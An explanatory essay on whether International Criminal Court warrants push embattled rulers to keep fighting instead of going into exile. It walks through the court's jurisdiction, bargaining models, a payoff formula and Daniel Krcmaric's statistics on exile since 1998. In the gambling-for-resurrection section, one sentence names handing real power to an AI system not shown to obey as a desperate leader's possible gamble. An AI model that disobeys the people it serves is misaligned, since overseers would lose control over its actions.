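# Whether International Criminal Court Indictments Make Leaders Fight On Rather Than Step Down

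## What an ICC warrant is and why exile matters

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other mass crimes. Its judges can issue a warrant for the arrest of anyone within its jurisdiction, and have several times done so for a sitting president or prime minister. Critics object that a warrant may take away an option that rulers losing a war or facing a revolt used to have, which was to give up power and move abroad. The warrant remains in force after a ruler leaves office, and more than a hundred countries have a duty to carry it out. A ruler who expects to be imprisoned if he steps down has a reason to keep fighting, and other people suffer while the war continues.

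Many rulers fought to the end before the ICC existed, so a single ruler who fights on under a warrant is little evidence that the warrant caused it. To tell whether it did, one has to ask what he would have done without it.

An ICC warrant is an order by the court's judges to arrest a named suspect. Newspapers often call these warrants "indictments", a term that other tribunals use but the ICC does not.

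### Whom the court can reach

According to an International Criminal Court booklet, 120 states adopted the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on 17 July 1998. Under the treaty, the court can try four crimes. Genocide means killing or similar acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture and deportation within a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of armed conflict, such as deliberately bombing or starving civilians. Aggression is one state's use of armed force against another's sovereignty or territory.

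A member state or the UN Security Council can ask the prosecutor to look into a situation, which is called a referral, or the prosecutor can start alone if a panel of judges agrees. Unless the Security Council made the referral, the crime must have taken place on the territory of a state that accepts the court's jurisdiction, or the suspect must be a citizen of one. The Council referred Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. The court's president, Tomoko Akane (2026), told the General Assembly in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* that the first conviction from either referral did not come until October 2025.

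The court has 125 member states. China, India, Russia, the United States and Israel are not members, according to Africanews' *ICC 'concerned' over withdrawal of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger* (2026). The court can still prosecute a non-member's ruler based on where a crime took place. The warrants for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, both rest on the location of the alleged crimes. This does not apply to the crime of aggression, for which the court cannot try a non-member's citizens unless the Security Council refers the matter. Without a referral, such a ruler can be tried for how he fought a war but not for starting it.

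The ICC is also a court of last resort, so it must leave a case alone if a national court is genuinely dealing with it. A trial that a friendly government stages to shield the suspect does not count, so a ruler cannot protect himself by arranging his own acquittal at home. He also cannot wait for the case to lapse, because the Rome Statute sets no time limit on prosecution.

### From a referral to a trial

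The court's procedures differ a good deal for a ruler deciding what to do next, though news reports tend to conflate them. The standard of proof rises as a case proceeds.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | A member state or the Security Council points the prosecutor to a situation | Crimes within the court's jurisdiction appear to have occurred; nobody is yet a suspect |
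| Investigation | The prosecutor collects evidence, both incriminating and exonerating | A reasonable basis to proceed |
| Warrant | Judges order the arrest of a named person | Reasonable grounds to believe that he committed a crime, and a need to arrest him |
| Confirmation of charges | Judges decide whether the case goes to trial | Substantial grounds to believe that he committed the crime |
| Trial | Three judges hear the case | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

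A referral can alarm a ruler because he may expect to be a target, but the prosecutor is still free to pursue his generals, the rebels, or nobody. A warrant against him removes that doubt, though many steps remain before any conviction. Judges may instead issue a summons, a milder measure, if they think the suspect will appear voluntarily.

The case of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, shows the later stages of the process. Prosecutors accuse him of crimes against humanity over killings in his "war on drugs". Judges issued a confidential warrant on 7 March 2025, and four days later the Philippine authorities put him on a plane to the Netherlands, as Infokava's *Duterte trial opens in The Hague* recounts. Judges confirmed the charges in April 2026 and the trial opened on 30 November. A verdict is unlikely before 2028. While president, Duterte had taken his country out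 of the treaty in response to the investigation, but the court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes that predate a withdrawal.

Duterte is only the second former national leader to appear before the court for crimes allegedly committed while in power, according to Head Topics' *Duterte Trial Opens at ICC Over Deadly Drug War Killings* (2026). The first, Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire, was acquitted in 2019.

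The court's founding treaty requires the accused to be present at his trial, so a case stalls without him. Judges may sometimes hold the hearing to confirm the charges in his absence, if he has fled or cannot be found. A ruler who stays out of the court's custody can therefore have charges confirmed against him but never receive a verdict.

### Why office protects a ruler and leaving it does not

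The ICC has no police. Its page *The crimes* says that it relies on states to arrest and transfer suspects and freeze their assets. Member states have a legal duty to arrest a suspect on their soil, and other states may choose to help. States comply inconsistently. The court has issued more than 60 warrants since it began, according to the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*, and Akane counted 32 publicly known ones that no state had yet carried out.

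Under Article 27 of the Rome Statute, being a head of state or government "shall in no case exempt a person from criminal responsibility", and immunities under national or international law do not stop the court from trying that person. This rule is under some political pressure. The United States, which objects to the warrants for Israeli officials, imposed sanctions on the whole court in October 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) warns of proposals among member states to appease Washington by exempting heads of state. Any such change would need approval by two-thirds of the members, then ratification. A vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest, according to an estimate cited in Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*.

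National courts work differently, which matters to a ruler who is thinking of leaving. International law gives serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers personal immunity from arrest and trial in other countries' courts, whatever the crime. This immunity ends when they leave office. Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, analysed what that would mean for Netanyahu if he lost power. Some ICC members have cited personal immunity as a reason not to arrest a serving leader whose country is outside the court's treaty. The court's judges reject this reading, and ruled in 2019 that Jordan should have arrested Omar al-Bashir while he was president of Sudan. Some members still use this excuse, but it applies only to leaders who are in office.

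Prothom Alo reports that in July 2025 France's highest court threw out a French warrant for Bashar al-Assad issued while he was president of Syria. The court noted that judges could issue a new one now that he was no longer president.

Under Article 58(4), an ICC warrant stays in force until the court orders otherwise, even if the ruler loses an election or resigns. The Security Council can halt a case for twelve months at a time under Article 16. A ruler who steps down therefore loses two protections against the warrant. His office no longer gives foreign governments a legal excuse not to arrest him, and he no longer commands the police who would have to arrest him.

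A leader under an ICC warrant is nearly safe at home while he holds power, though a coup or a lost war can deliver him to people willing to hand him over. He also risks arrest when he travels, especially if the warrant is secret. In July 2025, German authorities arrested Khaled El Hishri, a former senior official at a Libyan prison, on a sealed ICC warrant, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators. Serving presidents run less risk. In March 2026, ICC judges found that a member state had failed to arrest Putin while he was on its territory, and they sanctioned it by reporting it to the assembly of member states.

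### Exile before and after 1998

Rulers have always had reasons to fear losing power, since their successors may imprison or kill them. Exile let them leave office and live safely, often in some comfort, and it let their opponents remove them without a last battle. Other states took in even notoriously brutal rulers. Uganda's Idi Amin settled in a villa in Saudi Arabia, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier went to the French Riviera. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric, in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls this kind of exile a "golden parachute".

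The arrest of Augusto Pinochet gave later rulers reason to doubt that exile would protect them. British police detained Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, while he was visiting London in 1998, on a warrant from Spain. Krcmaric describes this as the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. The following year the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he could not claim immunity from certain torture charges.

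The ICC had no part in this because it did not yet exist; states had adopted the Rome Statute only a few months earlier. British police arrested Pinochet on a Spanish judge's warrant. Britain let him go home in 2000 on grounds of ill health, but only after he had spent more than a year in detention in a country he had thought friendly. After 1998, a ruler considering exile had to allow for the possibility that the host country's courts, or a third country's, might try to prosecute him, and from 2002 that a permanent international court might too.

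It is less clear how much more he had to worry. An ICC warrant leaves a ruler fewer places to go, but he can still seek shelter in one of the dozens of states outside the treaty. Their number is growing, and Akane told the General Assembly that six members had given notice of withdrawal within the reporting year.

### Three claims, and two kinds of threat

The statement that ICC warrants make leaders fight on combines three claims: that the prospect of prosecution makes leaders less likely to go into exile, that it makes wars last longer, and that it keeps rulers in office longer. Each can be true where the others are false, though Krcmaric links the first two, arguing that leaders who would otherwise have retired abroad keep fighting instead.

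If exile became impossible, wars would not necessarily last longer, because the rulers who would have fled might lose about as quickly and be killed or imprisoned instead. A ruler who cannot leave might also make a deal with the rebels that shortens the war and lengthens his presidency. A dictator at peace might stay in office because he fears a trial. Some wars would last longer under a warrant because the rebels, seeing their enemy branded a criminal, refuse to negotiate with him, whatever he would prefer. Evidence of fewer exiles, longer rule or longer wars is therefore only weak evidence of the other two.

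A second ambiguity, which causes more trouble, is between the general threat of prosecution and a warrant. The general threat is the chance that a leader who commits atrocities will someday face a court, whether in The Hague, in Madrid or somewhere else. Every such leader has faced it since about 1998, whether or not there was a case against him. A warrant is issued against one particular leader at a particular time. To measure the effect of the general threat, one would compare a leader's behavior with how he would have behaved in a world without international prosecutions. For a warrant, the comparison is with a world that still has the court and the treaty, but where the judges did not issue the warrant.

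The general threat of prosecution and a warrant against a particular ruler can have very different effects. A ruler who already assumes that he will be prosecuted if he falls learns little from a warrant and will act much as before. In his case, any harm may have come entirely from the general threat. Another ruler may have trusted a host country's offer of refuge until the judges named him, and then found the offer withdrawn. A sealed warrant cannot influence a ruler who does not know about it, but knowing that such warrants exist might make anyone who fears being charged wary of travelling abroad.

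Most of the statistics measure the effect of the general threat of prosecution. Krcmaric reports, for example, that since 1998 leaders who presided over mass atrocities have been about one-sixth as likely as other leaders to go into exile. Before then, the two groups went into exile at nearly the same rate. This finding is a comparison of two periods, and most of the leaders in it never had an ICC warrant against them.

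Warrants themselves are hard to study this way. The court has issued them for only a handful of sitting rulers, including Muammar Gaddafi, Bashir, Putin and Netanyahu, and it did not choose those rulers at random. Judges issue warrants where the alleged crimes are grave, often during a war, and the rulers may be ones who would have held on anyway. If they fight longer than other leaders, the warrant may not be the reason. A prosecutor deciding in wartime whether to request a warrant needs to know what that warrant would change, and comparing the years before and after 1998 cannot show this.

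## How a leader weighs leaving against fighting on

A ruler who is losing has to compare his likely fate if he fights on with his likely fate if he gives up. The second is hard to predict because his safety would depend on promises from people who no longer need anything from him.

### Why a successor's promise is not enough

Suppose rebels are closing in on a capital. Both sides could gain from a deal in which the ruler hands over power and the rebels leave him alone, since he would live and they would avoid a last battle. But he has to give up his army first, and after that he cannot make them keep their promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which means that both sides would accept a bargain now, but one of them could break it later with little penalty. Rebels face the same problem when they disarm in return for concessions. Krcmaric (2014), in *The Price of Justice*,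 gives this as a reason why civil wars sometimes continue after it is clear who will lose.

The new rulers may make a promise sincerely and later break it. A deposed president with friends in the army can return to power, and Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, notes that people who seize power in a coup have good reason to prevent this by exiling, jailing or killing him. In his data on how leaders lose office, about 8% of those who left in the regular way were exiled, jailed or killed, compared with 80% of those whom opponents removed by force or the threat of force.

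The rates are lower in counts that include every kind of departure. According to Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016), 6.5% of the non-Western rulers who have left power since 1989 went to jail and 2% died by violence. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 8% went to jail, 5% died by violence and 23% were forced into exile. These averages include presidents who lost an election and went home, so a ruler with rebels outside his capital should expect odds closer to Goemans's 80%.

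Goemans counts exile as a punishment, while Krcmaric treats it as an escape. Exile is worse for a leader than staying in power but better than prison. A leader who moves abroad no longer has to trust his successor, because the successor cannot reach him there.

The successor benefits as well, although *I’ll Be Back?*, a study of exiled leaders, argues that they can stir up conflict at home from abroad. A host can reduce that danger. Saudi Arabia paid Uganda's Idi Amin a monthly allowance on condition that he stay out of politics, according to Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2013), in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?*

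### Why a host's promise may fail too

A ruler in exile depends on his host. Exile was fairly safe when nobody pressed the host to give him up, but prosecution makes it less safe. Krcmaric's explanation is based on the difference in how a sitting ruler and a host state respond to pressure.

A sitting ruler will use every means he has to resist arrest, because his own survival is at stake and he commands an army. A country that shelters him after he leaves office has much less at stake and gains little from his presence, so modest pressure from other governments may be enough to persuade it that he is not worth protecting, as Nigeria eventually decided about Charles Taylor of Liberia.

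Foreign governments might try to reassure a ruler by promising not to prosecute him. But they make that promise to end a war, and once he has given up power, they no longer have that reason to keep their word. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent because the person making it will later prefer to break it. The governments negotiating with him also cannot bind everyone who might prosecute. The ICC's prosecutor and judges in other countries are independent of them, and voters may replace the ministers who made the offer.

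Larcom and colleagues quote David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, speaking about Syria's Bashar al-Assad in November 2012. Cameron said that a safe exit could be arranged, though not to Britain, and that he would also favour Assad facing "the full force of international law". Assad had little way of knowing whether the safe exit or the call for prosecution would count for more a few years later.

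Krcmaric concludes that "culpable" leaders, those whose states have committed mass atrocities, will hesitate to leave even when no court has charged them, because a court can still charge them later. If he is right, a warrant gives these leaders more reason to stay only to the extent that an open prosecution is worse for them than a likely one.

Rulers still accept these offers. Larcom and colleagues point out that Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali went to Saudi Arabia in 2011 and Yemen's Abdullah Saleh took an amnesty in 2012, several years after Nigeria had handed Taylor over. They suggest that an offer at least delays prosecution and leaves a good chance of avoiding it altogether, and that outsiders have rarely broken such promises. Even a doubtful promise therefore has some value, which depends on how likely the ruler thinks it is to hold.

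### The comparison as a formula

Let staying in power be worth 1 to the leader and defeat at home be worth 0. Safe exile is worth 0.5 and a trial abroad 0.1. Write *p* for his chance of winning if he fights on, and *s* for the chance that exile stays safe. He fights on if

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 > *s* × 0.5 + (1 − *s*) × 0.1

The left side is *p*, his chance of winning, so he prefers to fight when *p* is above the value on the right. If he is 95% sure that exile will stay safe, this threshold is 0.475 + 0.005, or 48%. If a warrant cuts his confidence to 40%, the threshold falls to 0.20 + 0.06, or 26%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a dictator values exile.

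In this example, the warrant changes the decision only for a leader who puts his chance of winning between 26% and 48%. A leader at 60% would fight even without a warrant, and one at 15% would leave even with one, although he thinks exile will more likely than not end in a trial. The concern is therefore rulers who are losing but still have a real chance of winning. The decision depends on the ruler's own estimate of that chance, and a dictator whose generals are afraid to bring him bad news may think he is winning when he isn't.

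The example also separates the effect of a warrant from that of the general threat of prosecution. Suppose the spread of international trials had already lowered the leader's confidence in exile from 95% to 60% before any court named him. His threshold would have dropped from 48% to 34%. If a warrant then lowered his confidence to 40%, his threshold would fall to 26%. The general threat would account for 14 points of the 22-point drop and the warrant for 8.

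### When a warrant changes little, and when it helps

These results depend on the assumptions. The table shows how high the chance of winning must be for the leader to fight on, with and without a warrant.

| Assumption | Without a warrant | With a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: *s* falls from 0.95 to 0.40 | 48% | 26% |
| Defeat means death, and a trial is much better (worth 0.3) | 49% | 38% |
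| He doubts that anyone will enforce the warrant: *s* falls only to 0.90 | 48% | 46% |
| He already distrusted exile: *s* falls from 0.45 to 0.40 | 28% | 26% |
| He can retire safely at home (worth 0.6) | 60% | 60% |
| No country will take him in, and defeat means death | 0% | 10% |

A ruler who expects to be killed by a mob or a firing squad may prefer a trial in The Hague, since the ICC cannot impose the death penalty. If he values a trial at 0.3, losing his refuge matters less to him, and the warrant moves his threshold by only 11 points. Other rulers may prefer death to a trial. If a ruler values a trial at −0.2, the threshold falls from about 47% to 8%, and he will fight even when he is very likely to lose.

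An indictment also gives a ruler less reason to fight on if he doubts that his future host would hand him over. He has some grounds for doubt, since states often fail to arrest suspects.

Some rulers can step down without going into exile. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) studied transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004 and found that outgoing dictators were less likely to face severe punishment if they could impose a constitution that stayed in force afterwards. If such a ruler is confident of a quiet retirement at home worth 0.6, the safety of exile doesn't matter to him.

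But a warrant may also make retirement at home less safe. A later government can hand him over, as the Philippine authorities did with Rodrigo Duterte. If the ruler puts the chance of this at 30%, retirement is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and his threshold for fighting on falls from 60% to 45%. Krcmaric adds that international pressure may make it harder for the opposition to offer an amnesty.

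In the last row of the table, the warrant makes the ruler more willing to leave. No country will host him and he faces certain death at home, so he loses nothing by fighting on, however poor his chances. If he can survive by surrendering to the ICC, he will do so once his chance of winning falls below 10%. The Congolese rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda, for example, gave himself up in 2013 when a rival group wanted to kill him.

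A warrant could also bring a ruler down by lowering his chance of winning. Suppose that chance starts at 50%, which is just enough to make him fight in the starting case. A warrant makes exile less safe, so the chance he needs in order to fight falls to 26%, but it also convinces some of his officers that he has no future, and they desert. If his chance of winning drops to 20%, he leaves. Winning may also be worth less to him, because victory does not cancel the warrant. If power under a warrant is worth 0.8 rather than 1, he needs about a 33% chance of winning before he will fight, instead of 26%. Both effects make him more likely to leave, while the loss of safe exile makes him less likely to, and the formula cannot show which side is larger in a given war.

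### Gambling for resurrection

The analysis so far assumes that the leader has only one way to fight, with one chance of success. In practice he can often choose between a cautious strategy and a reckless one, and a leader who expects to lose everything has a reason to be reckless. Scholars call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse it as a problem between a public and the chief executive who acts for it. The executive knows more than the public about a foreign intervention, so it is hard for the public to make him act as it wishes.

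Goemans describes the shared logic of this and related models as truncated punishment. Because a leader can lose office only once, a worse defeat harms him little more if he already expects to lose it, while a victory might save him. Ordinary people and soldiers have no such limit on their losses.

Suppose that a negotiated defeat would cause the country 10 units of suffering, and that a last offensive has a 30% chance of victory with no further suffering and a 70% chance of a disaster that causes 100 units. The offensive would cause 70 units on average, so it is much worse for the country than a negotiated defeat. But if the leader has no safe way out, a negotiated defeat is worth 0 to him because he loses power, while the offensive gives him a 30% chance of keeping it.

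The leader turns the gamble down if exile is 95% safe, which makes it worth 0.48 to him, but takes it if exile is only 40% safe and worth 0.26. The gamble could be an offensive, an attack on a neighbour, or giving real power to an AI system that nobody has shown will obey.

Goemans's earlier work on the First World War gives the idea some historical support. He argued that German and Russian leaders kept fighting a war they knew they were losing because of what they expected to happen to them after losing office, and that the overall risk of losing office could not explain their choices. Debs and Goemans draw a similar conclusion from a formal model in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, where leaders make more concessions for peace when losing office has milder consequences.

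Idi Amin went to war even though brutal rulers in his time could find safe exile. By 1978 parts of his army were in revolt, and he sent troops into Tanzania after the surviving mutineers. Goemans cites this as a case of a leader who went to war because he feared his own soldiers. The following year Tanzanian forces and Ugandan dissidents marched on Kampala, and Amin fled. The availability of exile may have spared Uganda a longer fight once his invasion had failed.

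Goemans acknowledges that the wider evidence on whether troubled leaders start wars to save themselves is mixed. He found that international conflict has little effect on a leader's risk of losing office in the regular way but a significant effect on his risk of removal by force, so he thinks only leaders who fear removal by force have this incentive. Most of this research is about wars between states and punishment at home. Krcmaric took the phrase from it and applied the reasoning to civil wars and punishment abroad. This extension is plausible, but the older studies did not test it.

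A leader can also use violence to get a better offer of exile. In the model by Larcom and colleagues, outsiders threaten to punish a dictator but give him an amnesty once they expect his future atrocities to be worse for them than going back on the threat. A moderately brutal ruler may therefore kill more people than he otherwise would, so that outsiders think he is more brutal than he is and offer him an amnesty to leave. A permanent court makes it more embarrassing for them to go back on the threat, so he has to use more violence to get the offer. In this model the court discourages some brutal people from seeking power, but those who do gain it may behave worse. This result depends on outsiders being able to offer him a deal he believes.

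### Gilligan's model and Krcmaric's reply

In Gilligan's model (*Is Enforcement Necessary for Effectiveness?*, 2006), a court with no police does not lengthen any ruler's time in power. The players are a leader who may have committed atrocities and a foreign state that can offer him asylum. The foreign state wants him gone, so before the court exists it will offer him asylum if that gets him out, even if it would have preferred to refuse.

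Gilligan then adds the court to the model. Some leaders are so likely to be overthrown that they would rather surrender to the court than try to stay in power. The foreign state no longer has any reason to offer these leaders asylum, because they will leave without it. Leaders in less danger would not surrender, so the foreign state still offers them asylum.

In the earlier example, a leader with perfectly safe exile leaves whenever his chance of winning is below 50%. After the court opens, a leader whose chance is below 10% gets no offer of asylum and surrenders, because a trial is worth 0.1 to him, which is more than he expects from fighting on. A leader between 10% and 50% still gets the offer and goes into exile, and a leader above 50% stays, as he would have done anyway. Everyone who would have left still leaves, but those below 10% now go to The Hague instead of into exile. A leader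 thinking of committing atrocities has slightly more to fear, so Gilligan concludes that the court may deter some atrocities.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in *Fuzzy Logic* (Duck of Minerva, 2008), accepted the model's logic but doubted its account of why states offer asylum. She asked why foreign governments, if they care so much about removing a murderous ruler, wait until he is about to fall. She thought they might take him in for more banal reasons, such as personal ties between heads of government. She noted that Malaysia had just offered a home to Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe.

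Her objection weakens Gilligan's hopes for punishment more than it weakens his claim about time in power. A friend who takes in a doomed ruler out of loyalty will do so even if the ruler could surrender to the court instead. The ruler still leaves, but he escapes trial, which reduces the deterrent effect.

Another criticism is that Gilligan treats the chance of being overthrown as fixed. *The Effects and the Effectiveness of the International Criminal Court*, a thesis that builds a rival model, points out that the court prosecutes rebels as well as governments, so some opposition groups may decide not to challenge a brutal regime. If this raises a ruler's chance of survival from 8% to 15%, he no longer surrenders in the example above, and he may feel freer to commit further crimes. On this account, the court can be counterproductive under some conditions.

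Krcmaric challenges the claim about time in power, arguing that Gilligan's result depends on assuming that sheltering a fugitive ruler has no downside for the host. He grants that this is reasonable for the ICC alone, since it cannot force a host to do anything. But other governments can, and powerful Western democracies have sometimes pressured states that shelter wanted men. He also observed in 2014 that no head of state, however desperate, had ever voluntarily surrendered to an international tribunal.

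The disagreement is about leaders in the example who put their chance of winning between 10% and 50%, and whom the foreign state still wants to persuade to leave. In Gilligan's model, the state honors its offer of asylum, so all of these leaders leave. If they think the state will probably give them up under pressure, the offer is worth much less to them. With *s* at 0.40, it is worth 0.26, and leaders who put their chance of winning between 26% and 50% stay and fight.

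## Whether the threat of prosecution has closed off exile

Gilligan and Krcmaric disagree about whether a ruler in trouble will believe a host's offer of refuge. Researchers can't observe that belief, so they have to look at which rulers go into exile. If rulers who have committed atrocities stopped trusting such offers, they should have stopped going into exile, while other rulers should have kept leaving about as often as before.

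Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found this pattern, with culpable leaders about six times less likely than others to go into exile since 1998. He gave the same figure in his 2015 dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma*, and "nearly six times" in his 2020 book of the same name. His 2014 draft, *The Price of Justice*, gave more than seven times. The coefficients and sample sizes below come from that draft, which describes the method in detail, and the published ones may differ.

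### How Krcmaric counted exiles

The data consist of leader-years, one for each year in which a leader held power for any length of time. A president who ruled from 1990 to 1999 contributes ten. In the draft, Krcmaric took his leaders from Archigos, a dataset that records who really governed each country and what happened to him after he lost office. Archigos stopped at 2004, so Krcmaric coded the years to 2010 himself, applying the same rules to news reports and secondary sources. The outcome is 1 in a year when the leader goes into exile and 0 otherwise.

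Krcmaric measured culpability with Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino's dataset of mass killings. A leader counts as culpable from the year his state begins a sustained campaign that intentionally kills at least 1,000 noncombatants from one group until he leaves power. Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea, for example, presided over mass killing from 1960 to 1980 and counts as culpable from 1960 until his rule ended in 1984. Krcmaric preferred mass killing to genocide as a measure because the legal definition of genocide leaves out political groups and requires a judgment about what the killers intended.

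He controlled for four other things that might affect whether a leader flees: the number of battle deaths that year, the number of attempts to overthrow the government by irregular means, how closely the country voted with the United States and its allies at the UN, and whether it was a democracy.

Krcmaric then ran separate logistic regressions for the years before and after the start of 1998. A coefficient of zero means culpable leaders had the same odds of going into exile as other leaders in similar circumstances, and a negative coefficient means their odds were lower. The last two columns of the table convert the draft's coefficients into odds ratios.

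| Period | Leader-years | Coefficient for culpable leaders (standard error) | Odds of exile relative to other leaders | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1997 | 5,257 | −0.074 (0.269) | 0.93 | 0.55 to 1.57 |
| 1998–2010 | 2,224 | −2.100 (0.851) | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.65 |

Before 1998, culpability made no detectable difference to whether leaders went into exile. After that, culpable leaders' odds of exile were about an eighth of other leaders' odds. The rate for other leaders hardly changed, so the gap does not reflect a general decline in exile.

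### How few departures the result rests on

The interval for the later period is very wide because so few rulers went into exile. Culpable leaders' odds of exile might have been anywhere from about a fortieth to two-thirds of other leaders' odds.

The draft does not give the number of exiles, but its measures of fit imply a minimum. A model with culpability and the four controls must fit the data at least as well as a model with no explanatory variables. If there had been 17 or fewer exiles in the later period's 2,224 leader-years, the model with no explanatory variables would have fit better than the one Krcmaric reports, so there must have been at least 18. The same calculation gives at least 83 for the earlier period.

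Very few of the later exiles can have been culpable leaders. At least one must have been, or the regression could not have produced a finite coefficient, and the size of the standard error suggests, as a rough estimate, two or three. If there were two, the exile of two more culpable leaders would have roughly doubled the odds ratio, from an eighth to a quarter.

It seems fair to conclude that culpable leaders went into exile less often after 1998, but to treat "six times" as a very approximate figure. The difference between the two periods' coefficients is about 2.3 times its standard error, which chance alone would seldom produce. Krcmaric also repeated the analysis with a form of regression meant for rare events and got consistent results.

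Another drawback of leader-years is that most of them belong to rulers who were in no danger. A ruler can fail to go into exile because he refuses to leave, because nobody threatens him, or because his enemies kill him first. The controls for war and attempted overthrow address only part of this problem. For example, the draft also estimates that after 1998, leaders who voted with the West at the UN were somewhat less likely to go into exile, although they should have had the least to fear from Western pressure on a host country. This is probably because they lost power by force less often.

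A better comparison would look only at rulers who fell and measure the share who went into exile. Krcmaric and Abel Escribà-Folch report in Good Authority's *Where do ousted dictators go?* (2017) that, after a long decline, fewer than 10% of ousted dictators were going into exile by 2012. That makes it less likely that exile became rarer merely because rulers were ousted less often. But the figure doesn't separate culpable dictators from the rest, so it cannot show that fear of prosecution caused the decline.

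Krcmaric also argues that the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from mass killing, which raises a further problem. If he is right, those who still kill on that scale after 1998 may be more reckless than earlier culpable leaders, or surer of winning, and might have refused exile in any decade.

He tried to rule this out by estimating two equations together for 1998 to 2010, one predicting which leaders commit mass killings and the other which leaders go into exile. If some unmeasured trait such as recklessness influenced both, the equations' errors would be correlated. He found no significant correlation, and culpable leaders were still less likely to go into exile. With so few exiles, though, the check could easily miss a real correlation. It also assumes that ethnic polarization and openness to trade affect killing but not exile, and either could plausibly affect how a ruler falls.

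A reviewer in The Foreign Service Journal (2021) saw the book's findings as a useful warning to policymakers that if they relied on international justice to prevent atrocities, they could expect civil wars to be longer, though possibly less violent.

### What changed around 1998

Krcmaric has given two accounts of why 1998 was the turning point. In the draft and the dissertation, he credited Pinochet's arrest alone. In the draft he rejected the Rome Statute as an explanation because it did not take effect until 2002 and gave the court no means of enforcement. In his 2018 summary and the book, he cites both the arrest and the statute. The arrest and the statute's adoption came within months of each other, so annual data cannot separate their effects.

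If Pinochet's arrest deterred rulers from going into exile, then national courts are mostly responsible for the change, and exile might remain unsafe even without the ICC. There is some evidence that politicians noticed the arrest. Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister, said that "all former heads of government are potentially at risk."

Another possible explanation is the end of the Cold War, which Good Authority's article concedes removed the superpowers' incentive to take in fallen rulers from around the world. That would presumably have made exile harder for all dictators, whereas Krcmaric finds a change only for culpable ones. But brutal rulers may have depended more on a superpower's loyalty, because few other governments wanted them.

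To test this, Krcmaric dropped the Cold War years from the earlier period, leaving only 1989 to 1997. Culpable leaders were still not significantly less likely than other leaders to go into exile. If the loss of superpower patrons had closed exile to them, a gap should have begun to appear in those years. The result is only weak evidence against the Cold War explanation, because nine years contain few exiles and the test could have missed a real gap.

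To estimate the date of the break from the data, he also calculated the share of the world's culpable leaders who went into exile in each year from 1960 to 2010, and ran a test that searches for the most likely single break in the series. It gave 1997, the last year before Pinochet's arrest, which fits his account better than 1989 or 1991 would. But the series consists of a handful of departures, and moving one or two of them could shift the date. The result was highly significant, but Zivot and Andrews designed the test to check whether a series drifts with no stable level to return to, while allowing for one break. A significant result therefore rejects drift but doesn't prove that a break took place.

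Krcmaric adds that later arrests reinforced the lesson of Pinochet's, and he lists those of Slobodan Milošević of Serbia, Charles Taylor of Liberia, Khieu Samphan of Cambodia, Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire and Hissène Habré of Chad. But dictators might have drawn a different lesson from these cases, because only Taylor and Habré had gone into exile, and Habré lived in Senegal for more than twenty years before his trial. Staying home did not protect the other three, who were arrested in their own countries.

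Krcmaric did not record whether any court had charged a leader, so the study measures the general threat of prosecution rather than the effect of warrants. The draft's data end in 2010, and by then the ICC had issued a warrant for only one sitting head of state, Omar al-Bashir. ICC warrants can therefore explain almost none of the decline in exile, even if the court's existence contributed to it.

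### Rulers who left anyway

Charles Taylor is the clearest example of why a ruler might distrust an offer of exile. In 2003 he gave up Liberia's presidency in return for a home in Nigeria, whose president announced that he would not hand Taylor to an international court. Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the deal, then pressed Nigeria to give him up, and it did so in 2006. The Special Court for Sierra Leone later sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

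But Taylor accepted the offer of exile five years after Pinochet's arrest, when the special court's charges against him were already public. He evidently thought exile was still worth the risk. His handover to the court three years later was a more direct warning to other rulers than Pinochet's arrest, because Taylor, unlike Pinochet, who was arrested while travelling abroad, had given up power in exchange for a promise of safe exile. If rulers learned from watching each other, as Krcmaric assumes, one might expect a second drop in exile after 2006. The draft's test looked for only one break, and its data end in 2010.

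Krcmaric most often cites the refusals of exile by Gaddafi, Gbagbo and Bashar al-Assad, which came at the very end of the period the draft covers or after it. The data include all three as rulers who did not go into exile in any year up to 2010, but stop before their crises played out. Gbagbo turned away a delegation of West African diplomats who urged him to leave, and opposition forces captured him a couple of months later. Krcmaric's theory predicts these refusals, although he presumably chose the examples because they fit.

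Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine fled to Russia in 2014, and Yahya Jammeh of Gambia went into exile in Equatorial Guinea in January 2017. Neither case is strong evidence against Krcmaric's argument, because their security forces had killed far fewer people than his threshold, and he expects such leaders to keep going into exile. In his book, he puts Burkina Faso's Blaise Compaoré and Bolivia's Evo Morales in the same group, as rulers who were "merely" unpopular or corrupt.

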